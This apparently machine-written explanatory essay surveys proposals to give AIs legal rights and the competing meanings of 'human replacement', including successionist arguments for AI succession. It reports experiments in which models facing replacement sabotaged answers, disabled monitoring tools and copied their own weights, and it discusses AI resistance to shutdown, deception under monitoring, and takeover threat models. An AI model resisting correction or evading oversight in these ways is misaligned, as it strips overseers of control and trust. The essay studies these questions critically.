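# What "human replacement" means in debates over legal coexistence with superintelligent AI

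## What is legal coexistence with AI, and why do critics call it replacement?

Legal coexistence with AI is an arrangement in which humans and AIs both hold rights and duties under the same legal system. An AI could then keep money in its own account, sign enforceable contracts, and sue a person who damaged it. Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that built it, which may alter or delete it at will.

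Interest in changing this comes largely from people who worry about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has a reliable method for giving such a system the goals its makers intend. Some writers have concluded that a legal settlement with these systems would be safer than trying to control them forever. Critics answer that a society that lets AIs accumulate wealth and influence has agreed to its own replacement.

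Three proposals set out the supporters' case. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a *Virginia Law Review* article, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, would go further, towards giving AIs the legal independence of an adult human. The essayist Guive Assadi focuses on property, arguing that owners have reason to preserve the system that protects what they own.

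### Misalignment and the trouble with permanent control

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not want. Salib and Goldstein say a system has a goal when its actions tend to bring about certain states of the world rather than others. Having a goal in this sense does not imply consciousness or feeling.

The problem starts with how developers train these systems. They let the system act, reward the actions that correlate with what they want, and repeat until it becomes capable, rather than writing in its goals directly. Many different goals can fit the same history of rewards, so the system may end up with one the developers never intended. For example, researchers trained an AI to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly. That reward was wrong, but training can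 also fail when the reward is correct. Another team trained an AI to collect apples in a grid full of monsters, where shields protected it. When the researchers moved it to a grid without monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed.

Even an AI with exactly the goal its developers intended would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can achieve nothing while it is off. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which experimenters told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with other goals would replace them. Some models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the tools that monitored them, or copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

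An owner with full legal power over such a system has reason to fight it even if their goals only partly conflict. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent. A replacement with eighty percent overlap would be worth much more to the owner, who will therefore want to retrain the AI or switch it off. The AI has reason to resist, and any resistance gives the owner, and perhaps the government, more reason to act quickly. Threatening the AI with further punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects the worst its owner can do.

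In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that an AI at the mercy of whoever runs it has every reason to pretend that it shares their goals. Closer monitoring then gives it a reason to deceive better, which leads to what he calls "a perpetual arms race of mistrust". He would keep controls and thinks rights can complement them, but he also thinks people who work on AI safety have underrated rights.

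There is strong evidence that training can produce unwanted goals, but the claim that control must eventually fail is less certain. Salib and Goldstein limit that claim, accepting that humans could control sufficiently weak AIs in the long run without granting them anything.

### What the AIs would get

The rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm are private law rights. They govern dealings between private parties and don't give their holders a share in government. Corporations already have these rights, and Salib and Goldstein rely on that precedent because a corporation is also a non-human agent whose goals can differ from everyone else's.

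The right to make contracts is central to Salib and Goldstein's package. Suppose an AI needs computing power for its own purposes and designs a vaccine for humans who own computers in exchange for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, either side could accept what the other provided and give nothing in return. The AI would also need property rights, because otherwise a government or a former owner could confiscate whatever it earned. It would need the right to sue for harm as well, because an offer from someone who may lawfully destroy you is closer to a threat than to a bargain. Salib and Goldstein admit that this last right is still vague, and they do not settle, for instance, whether an AI without emotions could claim damages for emotional distress.

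The proposed list of rights stops well short of citizenship. Its proponents oppose a right to self-improvement, because a sudden jump in an AI's abilities could upset the balance that peace depends on. They oppose a right to reproduce, because programs are easy to copy and AIs could soon outnumber humans by orders of magnitude. They also oppose broad privacy rights, which an AI could use to hide its development of dangerous capabilities. They take no firm position on votes, free speech or campaign contributions. Foreign companies and noncitizen immigrants hold fairly secure contract and property rights in the United States without full political rights, so AIs might not need full political rights either.

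AIs would have duties as well as rights. The law might require them to log how they use computing power and forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein think the rights make such duties enforceable, since a court can fine an AI only if the AI has something to lose.

Assadi gives a similar list in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He names the rights to earn wages, refuse tasks, make contracts, and hold any kind of property a human can hold, such as land or shares.

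Barnett's version is broader and less precise. He wants to integrate AIs into the legal system with many of the rights of adult humans, including ownership of themselves. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett (2025) distinguishes this from protecting AIs against harm. He argues that adults need the freedom to choose their work, earn an income and own things, as well as protection, and he expects advanced AIs to resemble adults in this respect. He would extend these freedoms gradually and restrict an AI that behaved unsafely.

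### What the rights are for

Salib and Goldstein justify their package on grounds of human safety and set aside the question of whether AIs can suffer. They doubt that even a right against arbitrary shutdown, which might seem to be the right an AI needs most, would make humans safer. Humans would lose roughly as much from that right as the AI would gain, so the AI would expect them to revoke it once it became inconvenient. A grand peace treaty would also fail, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would remain to hear the case. Ordinary trades are small enough for courts to enforce, and each leaves both sides better off. Salib and Goldstein use a game-theoretic model to argue that a long run of such trades is worth more to both sides than victory in a war.

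For legal coexistence to last, humans must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to do every valuable task more efficiently than people can. But they think AIs might still hire people, for example to maintain server racks, if computing power is scarce and the AIs have better uses for it. They concede that the arrangement would break down if the scarce resource were energy, which humans need to stay alive.

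If an AI could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and had nothing to gain from trade, they think giving it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." This limit matters for superintelligence, which would be more capable than the systems their article is about. The article covers artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before the incentives stopped working, and they may be right, but the article offers more assurance about the first AGI systems than about their successors.

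In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi wants a peace that would survive the end of human labour. AIs that own property depend on a general expectation that nobody will seize it. If AIs seized human property, each AI would have reason to fear losing its own. He compares this to the position of Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere, and that humans who lived entirely off their investments would be safe for the same reason, even if no AI had any use for them.

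He adds a commercial argument that Salib and Goldstein do not make. A company whose AI keeps its own wages recovers the cost of training only if the AI chooses to pay it back, so the company has a stronger incentive to solve alignment.

Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs that cannot coordinate perfectly. He says it fails if one system leaps far ahead of the rest, or if AIs can easily respect one another's property while taking everyone else's. In an essay last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of a rapid, software-driven leap at 5 to 10 percent. He called the estimates behind that figure extremely noisy, so it is not very reliable.

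Barnett shares the concern with safety. If AIs can pursue their aims openly, they have less need to deceive anyone, and if they turn out to be aligned, little is lost under the policy, because an aligned AI could donate its income to the humans it serves. But he also thinks that AIs may have a claim to freedom in their own right. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) asks the reader to imagine parents who order a child genetically engineered to serve them, and who rewrite the child's preferences whenever it wants something else. Most people would find this horrifying. He sees no reason to judge the same treatment of an equally sophisticated AI differently just because it is not biological.

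The weak point in Barnett's argument is whether AIs will have minds of the relevant kind. He gives reasons to expect that they will, including that consciousness seems widespread in animals and so may come with the abilities that intelligent action requires. These reasons make the premise plausible but don't establish it. If AIs do have such minds, a decline in human dominance would not be a failure in itself, because the beings who gained influence would have interests that matter too. Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on this premise.

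Giving AIs legal rights is also meant to increase prosperity. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short companion to Salib and Goldstein's work, likens AIs without rights to serfs, who had little reason to work hard or invent anything because someone else kept the proceeds. It cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18 percent. The comparison assumes that AIs would withhold effort as serfs did, which is more likely if their goals differ greatly from their owners'. The proposed remedy for wealth moving to AIs is taxation and redistribution.

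### The charge of a disguised handover

The critics' general argument is that if AIs can legally earn and own property, those that outperform humans at nearly everything will accumulate wealth faster than humans do. That wealth will bring them influence over the law, while courts protect what they have gained. They conclude that granting these rights settles who runs the world, without a war or a vote on the question.

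Salib and Goldstein raise a version of this objection to their own proposal. "Rights are empowering," they write, and contract and property rights might let AIs gather enough resources to disempower humanity. They reply that an AI capable of winning a war may still do better by trading, and that legal duties could slow its growth in power. This reply addresses the fear of an attack much better than the fear that humanity will decline by lawful means, since AIs would keep accumulating resources during a profitable peace.

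The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises both fears in the comments on Barnett's essay on freedom. Barnett's side had drawn support from a comparison with corporations, which pursue their own interests yet mostly stay within the law. Byrnes finds the comparison unsettling because corporations capture their regulators, and AIs might likewise gain influence over the rules meant to bind them. He also points out that large retailers drive small shops out of business, and that AIs might push human wages below subsistence.

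He also doubts that AIs would stay within the law, because an AI without friendly motives will look for ways to cross any line the law draws. He says that giving AIs property to stop them from scheming for it is like giving burglars your money to stop them from picking locks. Barnett answers that crime is a poor strategy for most goals. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would do better to buy and manufacture them openly than to break the law and risk deactivation. Byrnes thinks this underrates how much human institutions depend on nearly everyone caring about fitting in and following norms. A society made up mostly of agents who don't care about these things would need far stricter enforcement, which it might not get.

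Other sceptics question whether there would be any settlement. In *On owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen expects something that "totally wipes out all existing structures", including property. By contrast, a reader of Barnett's moral essay doubted that AIs would grow rich, arguing that competition from cheap copies would push their wages down to subsistence, while humans would start out owning everything. If so, wages alone would not bring about the handover.

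### One word, several outcomes

Barnett and Byrnes both describe a world in which humans have lost their dominance. In what Barnett calls "peaceful human disempowerment", humans would lose much of their "current relative influence over the world" but would still be alive, and possibly richer than before. In Byrnes's scenario, AIs gain more and more bargaining power until they "take everything the humans own including their atoms", which leaves no one alive. "Replacement" can refer to either outcome, or to several in between.

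Biological extinction means that no biological humans remain alive. Loss of political power means that humans no longer decide, formally or in effect, what the law is and how officials enforce it. A shrinking share of resources means that humans own a falling fraction of total wealth, even if they grow richer. Demographic minority status means that the AIs that count as persons or members of society outnumber humans. Cultural displacement means that AIs rather than humans produce, select and pass on most of a society's culture.

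## What can "human replacement" mean?

### Five outcomes and a measure for each

Biological extinction means that no living humans remain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the same test, and they treat a population that can no longer reproduce as a separate case because its members are still alive. A disaster that killed 99 percent of people would not meet this test. Extinction might also happen without harming anyone. Barnett suggests that people could adapt to a world of powerful AIs by uploading their minds onto computers. If everyone did so and no human bodies remained, humans would be biologically extinct, regardless of what the uploads thought.

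Political power has no natural unit. It includes the formal right to vote, legislate, judge and command the police, but it also depends on whether the law would change if most humans wanted it to, and whether officials would enforce the new version. Humans who cast every vote but never get a result that AIs oppose have lost political power in practice. Losing direct control of AI systems is different from losing political power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without controlling the AIs, much as voters can set a tax rate without running the companies that pay it.

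The share of resources is the fraction of all wealth that humans legally own. If human shareholders own a company that AIs run entirely, its assets count as human wealth, so the share can be high even when humans have little say over how their property is used.

Whether humans are a minority among humans and AI persons depends on how the AIs are counted. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another. A single model can run as a million simultaneous copies, and a court could treat them as one person or as a million. A legal ruling could therefore make humans a minority even if no new AI systems were started.

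To measure human replacement in culture, we need to know at least what share of new works humans make and what share of decisions about what to publish, recommend or teach they make. One share can be high while the other is low, as when an algorithm chooses among songs that people wrote or a human editor chooses among novels that AIs wrote. Cultural displacement requires AIs to do most of the creating, most of the selecting and most of the passing on of culture.

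### Relative or absolute, peaceful or violent

None of these measures shows how bad an outcome would be for the people living through it. That depends partly on whether the loss is relative or absolute. In a relative loss, humans have less influence than AIs but live at least as well as before. In an absolute loss, they can no longer meet their own needs or protect themselves.

The meaning of "replacement" also depends on whether the group loses or its members do. Barnett borrows a comparison with the landowning aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Over a century or two they lost that position as a class, yet many invested in industry and grew richer. Others kept what they had, since most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Conversely, if a few people owned all the shares, humanity's total wealth could rise steeply while most people ended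 up with nothing.

Barnett contrasts peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose influence but not their lives, with a violent kind. Even the peaceful kind could eventually reduce human influence to a very low level. He lists several things that would disqualify a transition from being peaceful:

- AIs later turn hostile and try to annihilate humanity.
- AIs subvert legal and political processes so completely that humans lose all their rights.
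- AIs heat the atmosphere until humans die, even if the deaths are only a side effect.
- AIs steal humanity's wealth and leave people dramatically poorer.

So "peaceful" describes both how the change happens (by cooperation and within the law) and how it turns out (humans keep their rights and are not destitute). But AIs could outcompete human workers until wages fall below the cost of food, a possibility Byrnes raised, without breaking a law or attacking anyone. Humans would still suffer an absolute loss. This case fits neither Barnett's examples of violent disempowerment nor his description of the peaceful kind, in which both groups benefit. A critic can therefore accept everything he says about peaceful disempowerment and still doubt that lawful competition would lead to it.

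A loss can also be reversible or permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. They say this could happen even if humans survived and prospered. Handing decisions to AIs is not enough to make the loss permanent, because people may keep the right to overrule the AIs, the option of replacing them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when these safeguards stop working. Barnett says how far human influence might fall but not whether humans could recover it, so some of his peaceful futures would meet this definition and some would not.

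### How AIs could gain power without humans losing it

Bales uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He excludes cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power from everyone else, and cases where the world becomes too complex for people to steer. Most writing on takeover tries to show that AIs might gain vast power. Bales takes that as given and asks whether humans would then lose their power.

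The answer depends on what power is. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things oneself. From these he derives three ways humans could be worse off. Domination is illegitimate power over humans. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, including finding food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. It is broader than losing control of the law, and a human dictator would not cause it, because a human would still be making the decisions.

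Domination has to come at someone else's expense, but power-to does not. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, while the patients also gain years in which to do things. Bales shows that people confuse these two meanings of power when they argue that humans must lose power if AIs gain it. The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal, which is a point about power-to.

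The argument therefore needs extra premises, each of which could be false. AIs might want power over humans in order to use human labour or to stop humans from interfering. But weak AIs couldn't get it, and very strong ones might have nothing to gain from human workers and nothing to fear from human resistance. The motive exists only in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, and he is not sure there is one. Even in that zone, force may be a poor method, because humans could retaliate, perhaps in alliance with other AIs, and trade might secure the same labour at less risk. An AI with a modest goal, such as giving advice on one share purchase in the next minute, would also have little use for controlling civilisation.

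Even if AIs trade with humans, they might use economic ties to wield power over them. Bales notes that critics accuse the Bretton Woods institutions (the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund) and China's Belt and Road Initiative of doing this to weaker countries. Competition for resources is a more serious danger. An AI with a goal that has no upper limit might take everything it could, leaving humans unable to live well even if they were neither useful nor threatening to it. Many AIs that each want few resources, which Bales compares to locusts, could together have the same effect.

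In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans are safe, prosperous and self-governing, but they have a say in very little of what happens. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and admits that others may not call it disempowerment. He also considers a shared society in which AIs have most of the control. If those AIs had moral status and far outnumbered humans, their greater influence might be just, but he adds that this would not mean people deciding today whether to create them should want that result.

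Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AIs are far more capable than humans, have goals of unlimited scope and pursue power without restraint, but he finds the arguments for those premises speculative. The rapid progress in AI since he wrote supports the premise about capability much more than the premises about goals and the pursuit of power.

### A worked example

Consider a society of 10 billion humans and 990 billion AIs, in which every AI counts as a person. The human population is the same size as before the AIs arrived, when humans owned everything. Total wealth has since grown 500-fold and humans hold 2 percent of it, so they are on average ten times richer than before. Humans hold all the votes, and AIs make 95 percent of new cultural works.

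In this scenario, humans are not extinct, but they make up only 1 percent of the population, and their share of resources has fallen from 100 percent to 2 percent. Because their share of wealth is still double their share of the population, the average human is about twice as rich as the average AI.

The figures don't show whether humans have been replaced in the other two senses. Humans who hold all the votes have kept political power if officials carry out what voters choose. But if legislators pass whatever AI advisers draft because no human can follow it, humans have lost that power even though they still hold every vote. The 95 percent covers only the making of culture. AIs have displaced humans in the full sense if they also do most of the work of deciding what survives, but not if human editors, teachers and audiences still decide.

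If total wealth had grown 20-fold instead of 500-fold, humans with the same 2 percent share would be poorer in absolute terms, with 40 percent of what they once owned. If the 990 billion AIs were copies of a thousand models and the law counted each model once, humans would again be an overwhelming majority but would still own only 2 percent of the wealth.

We can isolate each sense of "human replacement" by making one change to a world in which 10 billion humans own everything, decide the law, and make and select their own culture, and in which no AI counts as a person.

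| The change | The sense that now holds | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| An AI administration writes and enforces the law, and humans cannot remove it | Loss of political power | All wealth, their numbers and their culture |
| Ten million AIs become persons and come to own 98% of a larger economy | Shrinking share of resources | 99.9% of the population, control of the law and their culture |
| 990 billion AIs become persons but own nothing and have no vote | Demographic minority status | All wealth, control of the law and their culture |
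| AI tools that nobody counts as persons make, select and teach 95% of culture | Cultural displacement | All wealth, their numbers and control of the law |

Unlike the other kinds of replacement, extinction causes all the other losses at once if AIs carry on without humans, because dead people can't own property, vote or write songs. Bales allows for a partial exception, in which AIs carry out a plan that humans left behind. If the AIs also stop working, humans are extinct but have not been replaced.

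The table shows that the senses are logically separate, but not that any of these worlds would last. For example, AIs with 98 percent of the wealth might well find a way to influence the law.

History offers partial examples of one kind of replacement without another. Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority governed a Black majority that could not vote in national elections until 1994. The case shows that numbers alone don't bring control, though it doesn't isolate political power, because the majority had also lost most of its land. In the worked example, AIs are the voteless majority and humans rule with 1 percent of the population. That arrangement is uncomfortable to defend if the AIs are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. Ancient Greece is a clearer case of losing political control without losing cultural influence. Rome conquered it in the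 second century BC and took over its government, yet educated Romans learned Greek and hired Greek tutors for their children.

### How surveys merge the senses

Forecasts of AI risk often combine several of these outcomes into one number. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives three versions of the question, and no respondent saw more than one.

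| What would cause the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A researcher who gave extinction a 5 percent chance and ruled out every other kind of disempowerment would answer "5 percent", and so would one who thought extinction impossible but gave permanent rule by AIs a 5 percent chance. The results don't distinguish between these two views. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether a future in which humans were rich and safe but powerless counted as "similarly permanent and severe".

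There is also reason to distrust small differences between the versions. Failure to control AI is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it should be no more probable than the outcome from AI advances in general, yet it received the higher median. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording had substantial effects elsewhere in the survey. Only 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part, but they checked whether the response rate had skewed the results and found no signs large enough to matter much.

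Later accounts often mentioned only extinction, although the question also covered disempowerment. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the combined figure as the chance that AI would "wipe out humanity". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that estimates of "doom" may refer to extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, yet it reports the 14.4 percent mean as "extinction risk". The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, is more careful and refers to "something like human extinction". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the combined wording for an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent.

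Estimates have been lower when the question covered only extinction. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey on how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The two studies surveyed different people, so the wording of the questions may explain only part of the gap.

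Yahoo News and YouGov did ask about extinction and loss of control separately when they surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Fifty-three percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Some people evidently expect humans to lose control and survive, although the question was about control of AI, not of the law.

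An expert panel in May and June 2026 also separated deaths from political change, but in a different way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The same experts gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two more of the world's largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Neither figure measures human replacement, because such a catastrophe could leave almost nine in ten people alive and authoritarian governments may still consist of humans.

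Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* separates displacement from catastrophe most clearly. It reports a smaller, earlier exercise that the same institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 forecasters and experts, split into a group worried about AI and a sceptical group. The institute asked both groups for the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and for the year when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The worried group's median answers were 20 percent and 2045, and the sceptics' were 0.12 percent and 2450. So even the typical worried participant expected humans to lose their dominance within a few decades but probably survive.

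## Do supporters of legal coexistence accept human extinction?

The main supporters of legal coexistence want living humans to survive. Salib and Goldstein propose AI rights as a way to prevent extinction, and Barnett opposes any transition that kills people or leaves them destitute. The people who accept extinction are mostly successionists, who hold that AI replacing humanity would be good, or that it is inevitable and people should welcome it. The two groups overlap a little. At least one prominent successionist also wants AIs to live as free citizens, and Barnett welcomes a world in which AIs hold most of the power.

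### What successionists say about human survival

Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* credits earlier versions of the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. Moravec called future machines "mind children" and said they alarmed him less than they alarmed many others, because he saw them as "ourselves in more potent form". In his book *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should bow out once they could no longer contribute, though they could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first. He seems to have expected biological humans to disappear eventually, and to have wanted their last years to be pleasant.

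Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, has a less clear position. He hopes for a "worthy successor", an AI that is more capable, intelligent and able to survive than all of humanity, and therefore has more moral value. In Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he predicts that humanity would "fade out" soon after AGI arrives, and hopes people can secure "a nice way of bowing out". But according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, his stated aim is an intelligence so wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. That aim concerns who should be in charge, and humans could hand over the decision and go on living. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites Faggella as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, yet remains open to digital species replacing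 humanity as we know it.

The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that advise the US government. They disagreed about survival:

- Transhumanists wanted some version of humanity to continue, with enhanced bodies and eventually uploaded minds.
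- A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through.
- A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit.

Samuel's conversations over drinks with a couple of dozen guests show that at least one person who works at a leading AI company accepts human extinction outright. We can't tell from them how common each view is, and Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers.

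Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". His reasoning starts from the physical claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy. This doesn't require anyone to die, but it gives no reason to keep humans alive if machines capture energy better, so his position is better described as indifferent to human survival than hostile to it.

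Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave the clearest version of the argument from inevitability in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

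Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Even if all four steps of his argument are right, they establish only that power and resources will move to these successors. He doesn't settle whether biological humans would still exist. He told Patel that he wants any change to be voluntary.

Elsewhere Sutton sounds like a supporter of coexistence. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends decentralised cooperation over central control, for both AIs and people. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI and humans both flourish as a result of such cooperation. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton, at a Toronto conference in 2023, suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools and expected them to work peacefully with humans who had different goals.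 In the same session he said they might become our "successors".

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told the Toronto audience that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. The disappearance of the Neanderthals after modern humans spread into Europe and Asia is a possible counterexample, although researchers still disagree about what caused it and whether Neanderthals were less intelligent.

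### Shiller's argument for a voluntary end

The most careful defence of human extinction is Derek Shiller's philosophical paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Shiller argues that people may one day be able to design artificial beings who live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently. He thinks humanity should then arrange its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

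He assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out the flaws that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.

Shiller then starts from a principle that most people accept, that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. Heavy pollution is an example. But a policy that changes the climate also changes who meets whom and which children are born. The people living in the polluted future would not otherwise have existed, so if their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, he reasons, it must be because it leads to a future with less well-being than another we could have chosen. The same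 reasoning supports improving the future, whoever ends up living in it, when we would give up comparatively little. Since human lives use land, energy and materials that could support better artificial lives, he concludes that our children should be artificial.

The extinction Shiller defends would not involve force or suicide. He imagines each generation being much smaller than the last, with the final humans living comfortably alongside their artificial descendants. He would not bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing" to do. He considers the objection that human imperfection gives life its depth, and replies that designers could make artificial beings imperfect too.

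A better objection is that ending the human species benefits artificial beings only by freeing the resources humans use. If AIs already had the rest of the Milky Way, as in Bales's example of a divided galaxy, clearing the Earth would add very little. Shiller could answer that even one planet might support a great many excellent lives. But his principle applies only when existing people lose comparatively little, and many people would count the end of humanity as a very large loss. He finds their attachment to the species understandable but sees no weighty justification for it.

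The first assumption is also risky to act on. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out that nobody fully understands consciousness or value, so replacing humanity might destroy something important before anyone identified it. If the successors felt nothing, there would be no well-being left to justify the replacement. The title of the *Martin Rees* episode of Faggella's podcast includes the condition "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Shiller assumes the artificial beings would be conscious, so his thesis wouldn't apply to unconscious machines, but people deciding whether to die out would have to know which kind they had built. They could create the artificial beings and keep humanity going while they found out, an option that extinction would remove.

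### What the coexistence proposals rule out

Salib and Goldstein call their proposal the "human-survival approach" to AI rights. They recommend it even to people who worry mainly that AIs might suffer, partly because it avoids unresolved questions about consciousness and partly because they think it would protect AIs better in practice. If someone showed that AI rights made human extinction more likely, Salib and Goldstein would have reason to abandon the proposal, but someone who thought extinction was the right outcome, provided the successors were good enough, would not be troubled.

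Barnett shared an earlier version of Salib and Goldstein's article in 2024 and said that it matched many of his own thoughts about AI governance. In his comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that the word "disempowerment" covered two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but live well, and in the other they are permanently poor and oppressed. Neither future involves human extinction, and he considers the first far less troubling.

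Barnett has also addressed the possibility that AIs could ruin people without breaking any law, for instance by buying up farmland for other uses. He said he would consider it bad if AIs' actions left a large fraction of humans destitute and dying, whether or not the actions were legal. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks automation will make it easy to provide for everyone. His critics have good reason to question that forecast, but it would be wrong to say he approves of the outcome they fear.

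Barnett accepts some risk of a violent takeover. He considers one unlikely and thinks the risk is justified because faster AI progress could save billions of lives through medical advances. This doesn't mean he favours a takeover, just as someone who boards a plane accepts a small chance of a crash without wanting one. The comparison is somewhat generous to him, since passengers choose to fly and most people have no say in how fast companies develop AI.

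### Does the successionist label fit?

Kulveit's essay is mainly about why successionist ideas spread. Many people who build AI know the argument that much more capable minds could escape human control, yet they also want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will surpass human achievements, or want to be on the winning side of history. Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve the tension between these feelings spread more easily, whether or not they are true. Believing that replacement is noble or inevitable lets AI developers see themselves as heroes instead of a danger to the world.

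Kulveit gives a plausible account of how a belief might become popular and supports it with quotations from well-known figures. He offers no measurements, but a survey could test his claim that the pressure is greatest among those closest to AI development. One reader doubted that most successionists feel the tension at all, and thought that they assume technological progress is good and never seriously consider the alternative.

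Kulveit also accuses successionists of claiming that the kinds of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good, then retreating when challenged to the claim that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable. The second claim is much easier to defend but provides little support for the first. A wiser humanity in the distant future might choose to hand over to AIs after long reflection, but that wouldn't justify letting competition between companies decide the matter now.

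Kulveit includes *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, among the materials he thinks people could use to build a successionist ideology. He files it under "inevitability" and quotes its claim that the only real choice is whether to hasten a technological revolution or wait for others to start it. This claim is about the arrival of technology. It could make people less willing to resist replacement, which is reason enough to list it, but it doesn't imply that humans will or should die out.

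Barnett is a successionist if "replacement" by AIs means that humans lose political power, but not if it means that they go extinct. He has said that a peaceful AI takeover, in which AIs gain legal rights and people hire them to run society, would be good. But in 2023 he described a scenario in which AIs gradually stopped listening to humans, ending in "human disempowerment or extinction", and called it very bad. When a critic later suggested that he had changed his mind, Barnett said he still largely agreed with that description, but should have distinguished violent disempowerment from the peaceful kind.

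The charge of retreating to a modest claim doesn't fit him well either, because he openly defends the bold claim that giving AIs rights would probably lead to a good transition. Salib and Goldstein are even further from successionism. They treat human defeat as something the law should help prevent, and they don't disparage humanity or claim that AIs deserve to inherit the world.

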